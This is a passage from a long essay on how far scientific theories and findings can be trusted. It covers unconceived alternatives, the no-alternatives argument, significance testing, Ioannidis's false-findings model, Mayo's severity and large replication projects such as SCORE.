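The answer is 0.80 if no unconceived theory could have produced the result, which makes c 0, and 0.43 if c is 1. It could be anywhere in between, because nobody can say how well a theory predicts something before knowing the theory.

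More evidence of the same kind can widen the range. Suppose the scientist gets four more independent results like the first. The first theory is now 1,024 times as probable as the second, so the second is practically ruled out. But the probability of the first theory can lie anywhere from 0.28 to 0.999. It is 0.28 if the unconceived theories made all five results certain, since the first theory gave them a joint probability of only 0.8^5, or 0.33.

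The low figures are pessimistic, because c is an average over all the unconceived theories, weighted by their plausibility, and most of them would presumably not make the results certain. The 0.3 is also invented, and a scientist who reserved 0.01 would have little to worry about. The calculation still shows that tests between known theories can establish which is better without establishing that either is probably true. Scientists need other evidence to argue for a small catch-all, and most replies to Stanford are attempts to supply it.

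### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Stanford's argument resembles an older one, the pessimistic induction, usually associated with a 1981 article by Laudan. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful but false. One treated heat as a fluid called caloric, and Laplace used it to calculate the speed of sound in air. If so many successful theories were false, today's may well be false too.

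In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) describes Stanford's argument as a version of underdetermination combined with a historical argument of this form. Stanford thinks his version is harder to answer. A realist can respond to the usual historical argument by saying that quantum physics is far more accurate than the caloric theory ever was, so the caloric theory's failure is a poor guide to whether quantum physics will fail. To answer Stanford in the same way, a realist would have to say that today's physicists are more imaginative than Newton, which is less plausible.

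One reply is that the parts of a theory responsible for its success usually survive. Stathis Psillos argues that Laplace did not need caloric to calculate the speed of sound, so his success gave nobody a reason to believe in caloric. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, sympathises but sees a difficulty. Someone who believes that all swans are white will correctly predict that the next swan in the Italian town of Urbino will be white. The prediction needed only the belief that swans in Urbino are white, but she has no way to know this until somebody finds a black swan in Australia. Similarly, scientists usually learn which parts of a theory were essential only after the other parts have failed.

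Alai still thinks that a risky prediction can show that a theory is at least partly true. Adams and Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position to within about one degree, and a guess would have been that close only about once in 180 tries. Alai infers a probability of 179/180 that the hypotheses essential to the prediction were true. But 1/180 is the chance that a false theory picked at random would have succeeded. The chance that a successful theory is false also depends on how many false theories there were to begin with, and Alai deliberately leaves such prior probabilities out of the formula. The prediction relied on Newton's theory of gravity, which turned out to be false, so the figure can apply only to some part of that theory, and we still have to work out which part.

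Stanford calls replies like Psillos's "pyrrhic victories". Realists who defend old theories by keeping only the parts that survived should be equally selective about current ones, but they cannot yet say which parts to keep.

In 1989 John Worrall suggested a more definite answer, that we should trust a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are made of. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in the ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but the same equations follow from the later theory of electromagnetism. Worrall's answer improves on Psillos's because anyone can identify the equations before the theory is replaced. However, many equations survive only as approximations, and the answer does little for sciences that rely less on equations, where some theories, such as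 pangenesis, had none.

Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out in 2011 that most science is recent. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, the share produced in the last 60 years is 1 − 1/2^3, or 87.5%. Most of Laudan's examples are from before the twentieth century, when scientists had done only a small fraction of the work done by now. Fahrbach concludes that today's best theories have survived far more testing than the ones that were rejected. This is a good reason to trust them more than caloric theory, but a weaker answer to Stanford, because scientists may publish a thousand papers that take a theory for granted without trying to find a rival.

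Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin, a large and well-connected community may think of more alternatives than a small one. Stanford replies that modern communities are worse at this. Darwin was a gentleman amateur who could pursue any idea he liked. Scientists became professionals in the nineteenth century, and after the Second World War they came to depend on grants that their colleagues review, so an eccentric idea can now lose them their livelihood. Stanford cites a 1977 experiment in which referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when its perspective matched their own. In another, from 2000, reviewers preferred fictitious studies of conventional treatments to equally strong ones of unorthodox treatments.

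These experiments show that reviewers resist unfamiliar ideas, but not that they resist them more than people did in Darwin's day. The experiments also involve only ideas that somebody has already had. Stanford could fairly say that scientists will spend less time looking for ideas they expect colleagues to reject. But his stronger claim is that today's communities miss more alternatives than earlier ones did, and that needs evidence comparing the two periods.

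### When nobody can find an alternative

Physicists were confident that the Higgs boson existed long before they found it, partly because nobody had come up with another general mechanism that fitted the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, try to show that this reasoning is sound. They ask whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, rather than whether it is true. They suppose that the theory has an unknown number of alternatives. Their two main assumptions are that a larger number does not make scientists more likely to miss them all, and does not make the existing theory more likely to be adequate.

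Under these and a few weaker conditions, they prove that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The proof applies to anyone who is not certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. It also assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, but *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption.

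The theorem does not determine how much the probability rises. As an invented example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or ten. Its probability of being adequate is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or 0.5 overall. If there are ten alternatives, scientists have a 0.4 chance of missing them all. When they search and find none, the probability that the theory is adequate rises to 0.67. But if the problem is so hard that their chance of missing all ten is 0.95, it rises only to 0.51. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may show mainly that the problem is difficult.

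Stanford's historical examples are evidence about how often scientists find the alternatives that exist. Darwin, for instance, couldn't think of a serious alternative to pangenesis. If scientists usually miss such alternatives, their failure to find any means little. Failing to find rivals therefore supports a theory more strongly in a field with a record of finding them when they existed.

Other critics object to the probabilities the argument starts from. Tushar Menon has argued that the argument has a significant effect only if scientists assign implausible prior probabilities to the number of alternatives. Dawid answers that the priors it needs are reasonable in a successful research field, but his opponents can dispute whether string theory belongs to such a field. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists,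 who think only observations can support a theory.

### Claims that nearly all scientists accept

Peter Vickers thinks that some scientific claims are safe from this problem. In *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) proposes a test that does not require anyone to assess the evidence directly. Under this test, a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. According to Vickers, no claim that met these conditions has been overturned. His examples of future-proof claims include "smoking causes cancer" and "human beings evolved from apes that lived on Earth several million years ago".

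The obvious counterexample is nineteenth-century physics, whose practitioners agreed on many claims that turned out to be wrong. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, excludes it because those physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He can be this strict because he offers the test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. But the exclusion makes his historical record much shorter. If only modern communities are diverse enough to qualify, most of the claims that passed have had only a few decades in which to fail, whereas Newton's theory of gravity lasted more than two centuries before it failed.

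Alai asks why such a consensus should be reliable. Vickers answers that scientists gain so much by criticising one another that near-unanimity requires enormous evidence. He also concedes that scientists may join a bandwagon, and in the end his test rests on an induction from past success. Stanford could challenge it with his own induction from past failures of imagination. A community of any size can agree on a theory because none of its members has thought of the alternative.

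Stanford may not need to challenge it, though. Vickers believes that both Stanford and van Fraassen accept facts like "smoking causes cancer", and that they differ from him mostly in emphasis. His examples are safe partly because he words them to leave the details open. Biologists could adopt an entirely new theory of how tumours form, and smoking would still cause cancer. Stanford's argument is about deeper theories like this, especially theories of things too small, distant or slow to observe directly. Vickers's test doesn't settle many of those.

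## How well statistical tests detect error

Even without a heating pipe, chance could have misled the bean researcher. Beans from one packet sprout at different times, so if she had split 400 untreated beans into two groups, one group would probably have sprouted a few hours earlier on average. Chance is a possible explanation for any such difference, whether in patients, pupils or seeds, and researchers usually deal with it by running a significance test.

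Suppose a new laboratory coats half of 400 beans, plants each one in its own pot and arranges the pots at random. The test then takes five steps.

1. The laboratory states a null hypothesis, which is usually that there is no effect. Here it is that the coating makes no difference to the average sprouting time.
2. It chooses a threshold, by convention 0.05.
3. It runs the trial. The coated beans sprout 6 hours sooner on average.
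4. It calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If the sprouting times of single beans have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 hours, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 30 × √(2/200), or 3 hours. Six hours is two standard errors, and chance produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 4.6% of the time. The p-value is 0.046.
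5. Since 0.046 is below 0.05, the laboratory rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant.

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the coating does nothing, so it cannot measure the probability that the assumption is true.

The threshold limits false positives to 5% of trials of useless coatings. A trial can also miss a real effect, and its statistical power is the chance that it will detect one. This trial has 80% power if the coating really saves 8.4 hours, but only 17% if it saves 3 hours. With 800 beans in each group, the power to detect a 3-hour saving rises to 52%.

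These figures concern only chance, so more beans would not have exposed the effect of the heating pipe.

### How many positive results are true

A threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee that 95% of significant results are true. That also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 0.35:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
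|---|---|---|
| 100 true hypotheses | 35 | 65 |
| 900 false hypotheses | 45 | 855 |

Of the 80 positive results, 35 (44%) are right. If the researchers raise the power to 0.8, they get 80 true positives and the same 45 false ones, so 64% are right. Low power therefore makes positive results less trustworthy, and it also causes researchers to miss true effects. The negative results in the table are right 93% of the time, but someone who called every hypothesis false without testing any would be right 90% of the time.

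If R is the number of true hypotheses for every false one, the general formula is:

share of positive results that are true = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + threshold)

Ioannidis (2005) based his argument in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* on this formula. A positive result is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than the significance threshold, and he thought much medical research fell short. His example was a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the researchers would find six of the ten, along with some 5,000 false positives. Geneticists later adopted a threshold of 5 in 100 million for such searches, which removes nearly all the false positives but requires much larger samples.

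Ioannidis then added bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. If u is 0.1 in the table above, researchers gain 6.5 true positives and 85.5 false ones, and the share of positive results that are correct drops from 44% to 24%. Competition can have a similar effect. If ten teams test each hypothesis and everyone ignores the negative results, about 99 true hypotheses and 361 false ones will have at least one positive result.

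In "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" (2005), John Ioannidis estimated that about 85% of findings are true in well-run randomized trials of treatments with an even chance of working. His estimate was about one in four for small early trials, and close to zero for searches in which false hypotheses outnumber true ones by a thousand to one.

Responding to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but called the proof partly circular. They objected that the model weakens all evidence so much that no study could provide more than modest support for a finding. Because of the bias term, the share of true findings could not exceed R ÷ (R + u), or 53% on the figures above, even if chance never caused an error. Ioannidis (2007) replied that this limit was a useful feature of the model.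 He added that even without bias, most findings from small or non-randomized studies would probably be false.

The formula is sound, but nobody has measured R or u for science as a whole. The "most" in the title is therefore a guess, and it is more likely to be right for small exploratory studies than for large trials. It also applies to findings that rest on one study. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the share of findings that are true.

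According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, critics have also questioned whether hypotheses divide neatly into true and false. A coating that saves four minutes has an effect, so the null hypothesis is false, but the effect is too small to matter to growers. If hardly any effect is exactly zero, false positives in Ioannidis's sense are rare, but this creates a different problem for anyone who hopes that significance tests will expose false theories.

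### Tests that get easier as they get better

A significance test resembles Popper's method in that researchers try to refute a hypothesis, but that hypothesis is usually the null, which few of them believed. Scientists normally want to test the alternative, for instance that a drug works better than a placebo, as van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) point out in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*.

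Suppose the bean researcher's theory is that seaweed hormones trigger germination. If she rejects the hypothesis that the coating makes no difference, she will probably count this in favour of her theory, although it is evidence only of some difference, which many theories could explain. A negative result would not count much against her theory either. She predicted only that coated beans sprout sooner, not how much sooner, so she can always say that the trial was too small to detect the advantage.

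In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a paradox: as measurements improve, a theory in physics faces a harder test, while a theory in psychology usually faces an easier one. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a statistics blogger admits to missing this point, although Meehl italicized it in his first paragraph.

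Suppose a physical theory predicts that some quantity is 10, when it is really 9. Physicists reject the theory if their measurement is more than 1.96 standard errors from 10. They will fail to reject this false theory 83% of the time if the standard error is 1, but only about 0.1% of the time if it is 0.2.

Suppose a worthless psychological theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation for unrelated reasons, so the theory has an even chance of predicting the right direction. In a one-sided test with 50 people in each group, the theory passes about 7% of the time. With 5,000 in each group, it passes 50% of the time, because the test almost always detects the difference. Meehl compared this to being impressed by a theory that predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

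The argument requires nearly all groups to differ at least slightly, and Meehl had data to support this. He and David Lykken analysed a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors answered in 1966. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) reports that they compared 15 characteristics, such as birth order, religion and liking for school, and found a statistically significant relationship in all 105 possible pairs. When they split the leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, 92% of the resulting 990 pairs were significant. For example, 83% of Baptist pupils said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans.

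With so many pupils, chance could explain very few of these results. The rest were real differences with complicated causes. Meehl called such differences the "crud factor". He calculated that if two characteristics typically have a correlation of 0.30, and researchers compare groups of 37 people, a theory matched at random with a pair of characteristics and a predicted direction will pass a significance test about one time in three.

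The 0.30 was an assumption, and Meehl said nobody knew the true figure accurately. He pointed to correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between the scales of a well-known personality test, but scales from one questionnaire probably correlate more strongly than characteristics picked at random. The problem should also be smaller in randomized experiments, where treatment is assigned by chance and the groups have no systematic differences beforehand. Meehl suspected in 1967 that almost any treatment has some slight effect, but by 1990 he limited his argument mainly to studies that compare people without assigning them a treatment.

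One remedy is for researchers to decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter. Serlin and Lapsley proposed this "good-enough principle" in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, their reply to Meehl. If the psychological theory above passed only if the difference exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, it would almost certainly fail in the study with 5,000 people in each group.

Theorists can also make more precise predictions. Van Dongen and colleagues invented an example with two treatments for trauma. The vague hypothesis is that treatment A helps fewer than half of patients and treatment B helps more than half. The specific one is that A helps 20% to 30% and B helps 70% to 80%. If the results are exactly 25% and 75%, the specific hypothesis gets more support from 4 patients per treatment than the vague one gets from 20. It would also lose support much faster if the results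 were different. Popper would have approved of such precision, but Meehl warned against forcing psychologists to predict numbers before their theories are developed enough to supply them.

### Severity

Popper wanted scientists to test theories severely, but never worked out how to measure severity in a statistical test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed a way. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she holds that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. The severity of the test is that probability.

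In *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, Mayo (2018) calculates how well a test detects error, using the example of a water plant whose cooling system should discharge water at no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of all 100 has a standard error of 1 degree. The average is 152 degrees, 2 above the limit.

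To find the severity for the claim that the true mean is more than 1 degree over, suppose the claim is false. The true mean is then at most 1 degree over. If it is exactly 1, the inspectors had an 84% chance of getting an average below the one they got, and if it is lower, the chance was higher still. The severity is therefore 0.84. The same calculation gives:

| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
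|---|---|
| More than 0 degrees over the limit | 0.98 |
| More than 1 degree over | 0.84 |
| More than 2 degrees over | 0.50 |
| More than 3 degrees over | 0.16 |

The inspectors have good evidence that the water is above 150 degrees, but poor evidence that it is 3 degrees above. A significance test would reject the hypothesis that the temperature is no more than 150 degrees in either case.

Severity is just as useful when a test finds nothing. Failing to find an error is good evidence that there is none only if the test would probably have found one. If the average had been 1 degree over the limit, the result would not have been significant, and the plant's owners might have announced that the water was safe. But the claim that the true mean is within the limit would have had a severity of only 0.16, because a plant exactly at the limit would usually have produced a lower average. The inspectors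 could have said with a severity of 0.84 that the water was no more than 2 degrees over.

van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's measure ignores context. Suppose that the normal temperature is 100 degrees instead of 150, that 153 would be an emergency, and that the inspectors again measure 152. The severity for "more than 153" is still 0.16, yet the plant obviously needs help. They conclude that scientists should judge evidence by comparing a claim with its competitors.

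Mayo replies that the inspectors would first report a temperature about 50 standard errors above normal, which is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong, perhaps with the thermometer. A reading of 152 is very unlikely if the true temperature is 100 degrees, but that does not make it good evidence that the temperature is above 153. If the true mean were only 153, the average would come out above 152 in 84% of cases. Mayo seems to be right about the evidence. The plant needs help because 152 is dangerously close to 153 and waiting could be disastrous, which is a reason to act before there is good evidence that the temperature is above 153.

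A reader of the 2018 post pointed out that Mayo's severities equal the probabilities a Bayesian would reach after initially considering all temperatures equally likely. Mayo answered that the numbers may agree while their interpretations differ. The numbers also differ if the Bayesian starts with an opinion. Someone whose initial estimate was 150 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1, would give the claim "more than 1 degree over" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.84.

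### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

These calculations assume that researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, but they can often choose among several. The bean researcher could compare sprouting time, root length, number of leaves, weight or the share of seeds that sprout. If the coating does nothing and the five measures are independent, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. If she reports only that one, her readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

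Applied to the earlier 1,000 hypotheses, this practice produces about 204 false positives instead of 45. If each true hypothesis affects all five measures, it also finds 88 true effects instead of 35, but the share of positive results that are right drops from 44% to 30%. In practice, the damage would be somewhat smaller because the measures would overlap, since heavier seedlings tend to have longer roots.

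Researchers have many other choices of this kind. Ioannidis mentions leaving out certain patients, looking at subgroups and changing the definition of a disease. Researchers can also test the data repeatedly as it comes in and stop when the result is significant. Testing five times at even intervals raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. None of this requires dishonesty, because each choice may seem reasonable to someone who has seen the data and expects an effect.

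Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about how to treat such cases. Many Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the ratio of probabilities in Bayes's rule. This ratio is the same whether the researcher fixed the number of beans in advance or kept adding more until she liked the result. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this and say researchers should control such errors when they design the experiment. Mayo thinks the evidence itself is weaker if the researcher kept adding beans, because that method had a good chance of producing a positive result even if the claim were false.

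Both sides can therefore recommend planning ahead. The bean researcher could name one main measure before the trial, or test all five at a threshold of 0.01, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive just under 5%. Her readers would still have to trust that she kept to the plan.

### Papers accepted before the results are known

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods, and decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. Researchers then have less reason to search for a significant result, and the journal cannot reject the paper for lacking one. According to *Registered reports*, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early version of the format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. A later comparison of papers the journal published over 17 years gave circumstantial evidence that the format had reduced questionable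 research practices.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The registered reports were all those they found published by November 2018. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A 96% share of positive results is suspicious even without the comparison. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, the share of positive results would equal the power of their tests, so reaching 96% would require a power of 0.96. Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that power in the field is notoriously low. In the earlier example, with 100 true hypotheses in 1,000 and a power of 0.35, only 8% of all results were positive. Ordinary papers must therefore leave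 out many negative results or turn some into positive ones through flexible analysis.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between 96% and 44% the new format caused, because researchers were not randomly assigned to it. They may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat studies they already doubt, and either would lower the share of positive results. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, tried to reduce this problem by pairing registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers. The comparison by Scheel and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of publication bias from that of flexible analysis, since registered reports discourage both.

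The share of hypotheses that were true can differ from the 44% success rate, because it also depends on the tests' power and significance threshold. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, 52% of the hypotheses would have to be true to produce that rate. With a power of 0.44 and the same threshold, all of them would have to be true.

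## What happens when studies are repeated

Few false positives should pass a second significance test. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 35 of the 80 positive results were true and 45 were false. Suppose other researchers replicate all 80 with new data, a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05. About 28 of the true results would pass again (35 × 0.8), but only about 2 of the false ones would (45 × 0.05). The share of positive results that are true would rise from 44% to 93%.

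The other 50 results fail to replicate. The replications miss a fifth of the real effects, so about 7 of these 50 results are true. A claim that fails to replicate therefore still has a 14% chance of being true.

These figures assume that chance produced all 45 false positives. If 10 of them came from something like the heating pipe, and the replications copy it, those 10 will pass too, and only 70% of the claims that pass will be true. Small replications with a power of 0.35 would miss 23 of the 35 true results, and about a third of the claims that failed would be true.

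### SCORE

Since 2019, 865 researchers have repeated studies on a large scale in a project called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by DARPA, a research agency of the US military. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they sampled 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals across fields such as psychology, economics, education and criminology. The main results came out in April 2026.

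In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew 1,500 eligible papers from the sample and looked for research teams with the expertise and resources to repeat them. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of the finished replications, so the 164 are not quite a random sample. The teams used the original materials where they could. Independent reviewers checked each plan in advance, as did an original author if one agreed. The median power to detect an effect as large as the one first reported was 99.6%.

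By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. For 49% of the papers, the replication succeeded. For another 40% it found no significant effect, and for 10% it found a significant effect that contradicted the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and 55% of the 274 separate claims were successfully replicated.

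The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results. Suppose a true correlation is 0.10 and a study has 206 participants, the median for the originals. The estimate has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so every study that gets a positive result exaggerates the effect by more than a third. About 30% of such studies would get a positive result, and if journals publish only those, every published estimate will be too high.

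The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling each original study with its replication and checking whether the combined result was significant. This is generous, since every original result was positive. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. This is harsh, because large replications have narrow intervals, and a replication that finds a stronger effect than the original can fail the test.

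### Repeating the analysis on the same data

Researchers can also check a study without collecting new data. A result is reproducible if repeating the same analysis on the same data produces it again, and robust if other reasonable analyses of those data produce a similar result.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, another SCORE team, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), looked for the data behind 600 of the papers and could get them from the authors for only 24%. Availability differed widely between fields, at 54% of papers in political science and 3% in education. The team counted a result as approximately reproduced if every number came within 15% of the published one and any p-value within 0.05.

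According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the 143 papers tested were at least approximately reproducible, and 54% were precisely reproducible. The first figure rose to 91% when the authors had shared both data and code. It fell to 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, though some of those failures may be the analysts' own mistakes. The reproducibility of papers with no available data is unknown.

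In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each of 100 papers. The analysts received the data and the question, and chose their own methods. Only 34% of their results matched the original within a narrow margin, and 57% within a margin four times as wide. The conclusions were more stable. In 74% of the reanalyses the analyst reached the original conclusion, in 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% found the opposite effect. Confidence intervals normally leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method, because researchers calculate them as if there were only one way to analyse the data.

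The SCORE researchers found that different measures of credibility were only weakly related. A paper that passes a reproducibility check may well fail to replicate, so the cheaper checks can't reliably replace replication.

The papers in SCORE are from 2018 or earlier, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) organised 67 teams to reproduce 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025, and reported the results in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, the article was fully reproducible in 58% of their reports and not reproducible at all in 9%. When they started from the raw data, these figures were 28% and 37%. Complete raw data were available for only 46% of articles, which must explain many of the failures. Researchers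 also make many choices in turning raw data into final data, such as which participants to exclude and how to construct variables.

The teams found at least one coding or reporting error in 63% of the articles. Most errors were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had one that could have affected the estimates or their interpretation. The teams also compared 50 articles with the plans that researchers had registered in advance. The researchers had departed from their plan in some way in 42 of these articles, and in 17 they did not tell readers. A registered plan is therefore a much weaker safeguard if nobody compares it with the article.

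Software may soon make it easier to check whether published findings can be reproduced. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI coding agents 221 tasks based on published studies. One agent got 93% right and the other 62%, although nearly all the tasks used results that people had already reproduced.

### Earlier projects

The best-known earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and published its results in 2015. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, reports that 97 of the original effects were statistically significant and that the replications had an average power of 92%. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have replicated, but only 35 did.

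Biomedical research has had similar trouble. The New York Times (2026) reports that when researchers repeated 50 cancer experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of the results held up.

Some projects found much higher rates, partly because they chose different studies. *Psychology, replication & beyond* contrasts the 2015 project with Many Labs, in which 36 research groups each repeated the same 13 psychology studies and 77% of the effects replicated. The organisers knew when they chose the effects that some had already replicated. A replication rate therefore describes a particular set of studies, so it would be a mistake to apply SCORE's 49% to chemistry or large drug trials.

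It is hard to tell whether replication rates are improving. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no overall trend. But the projects chose their studies and defined success in different ways, which could hide a modest improvement.

### What a failed replication means

When a replication fails, the original claim may be false, the replication may have missed a real effect, or the two studies may have differed in a way that affected the result.

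The median power of 99.6% in SCORE is the power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported. Original studies tend to overestimate effects, so replications can miss real but smaller effects more often than that figure suggests. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, will miss it about 35% of the time.

Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined how well the usual measures of success work with samples of the sizes found in SCORE. They concluded that one original and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a result has replicated, especially if the effect is small or zero. They suggest estimating the size of the effect from both studies together, while correcting for the fact that the original was selected for being significant. For 211 pairs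 of studies, they calculated which of four correlations was the most probable, and called a pair inconclusive if none had a probability above 0.75:

| Correlation that the two studies support | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 21% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| Inconclusive | 23% |

Although about half of the replications failed, the evidence clearly favours "no effect" in only about a fifth of cases. Many of the original claims seem to have been exaggerated rather than false. This conclusion may still be too favourable to the original studies. The method corrects for the selection of significant results, but if the original researchers also tried several analyses and reported the best one, the estimates will still be too high. The method also assumes that the original study and its replication measured the same effect, which researchers whose findings failed to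 replicate often deny.

### Hidden moderators

Researchers whose result fails to replicate often reply that the new study differed from theirs in some condition that nobody had thought important. Psychologists call such a condition a hidden moderator. The bean researcher made this kind of defence when she blamed stale extract.

When a study fails to replicate, it can be reasonable to object that the repeat differed from the original, because no study can be repeated exactly. Tyner and colleagues cite an American study from 2009 that showed participants material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and the original researchers and those repeating the study may disagree on that.

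*Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* describes a disputed finding that moving the eyes from side to side helps people recall words. An attempt to replicate it failed, but the article argues that the replicators could have used existing theories to work out which conditions would matter. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* attributes most failed replications to real variability, because human behaviour changes more with its setting than the things physicists study do.

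Differences between laboratories or participants don't seem to be the main reason replications fail, because laboratories that run the same study usually get similar results. *Kinds of Replication* describes Many Labs 2, in which researchers repeated 28 psychology findings with 125 groups of participants in 36 countries. Only 15 findings replicated, and it hardly mattered which laboratory ran the study or who took part. An effect that failed in one place mostly failed in the others too. The article also cites an analysis of 68 effects from similar projects, which found that most of the effects varied little or not at all between laboratories.

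Some authors blame failed replications on the replicators' lack of skill. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* looked at 100 replications of five studies and found that more influential researchers did not get larger effects.

Kunert also tested the defence that replications fail because the effects depend on delicate conditions. Some papers in the 2015 project had demonstrated their effect more than once, under different conditions. If the defence were right, these effects should have replicated more often than the rest, but they did not. Kunert thinks a better explanation is that researchers used flexible analysis to get a positive result each time.

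The cancer researchers also ran a second analysis that allowed for hidden differences between each original study and its replication. They assumed the two differed by about as much as laboratories typically do in projects with many sites. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that this analysis led to similar conclusions.

None of these tests rules out that an effect depended on a condition present in the original study and missing from every replication, such as the year. Replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10% of SCORE's papers, whereas chance would produce this only 2.5% of the time if there were no effect. Different conditions or bias in one of the studies probably explain some of these reversals.

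Hidden moderators are therefore a plausible explanation for some failed replications but a poor one for most. An author who suspects a hidden moderator can name it and run the study with and without it. If the author never does, blaming the moderator resembles the ad hoc rescues Popper objected to.

### Results that replicate without being true

A successful replication can mislead people too. *Openness and Reproducibility* (2018) gives the extreme example of a method that estimates a quantity from the number of observations alone, ignoring their values. Any two laboratories with samples of the same size will get the same answer, but there is no reason to expect it to be right. More realistically, two laboratories may agree because they ran the same faulty code.

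*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) models a scientific community mathematically to study how replication relates to truth. In this community, one statistical model is true and generates all the data. The scientists do not know which one, but at any time they accept one as the best so far. They take turns running an experiment, comparing a proposed model with the accepted one, and keeping whichever does better. Some repeat the previous scientist's experiment, some try small changes to the accepted model, and some propose models at random.

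In this community, the rate of reproducibility is the probability that the accepted model stays the same after a replication. The 2018 preprint of *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* includes a proof that this rate has no causal effect on how likely the community is to accept the true model in the long run, how soon it first accepts that model, or how firmly it then keeps it. In simulations, communities with higher rates tended to take slightly longer to find the true model (a correlation of 0.26).

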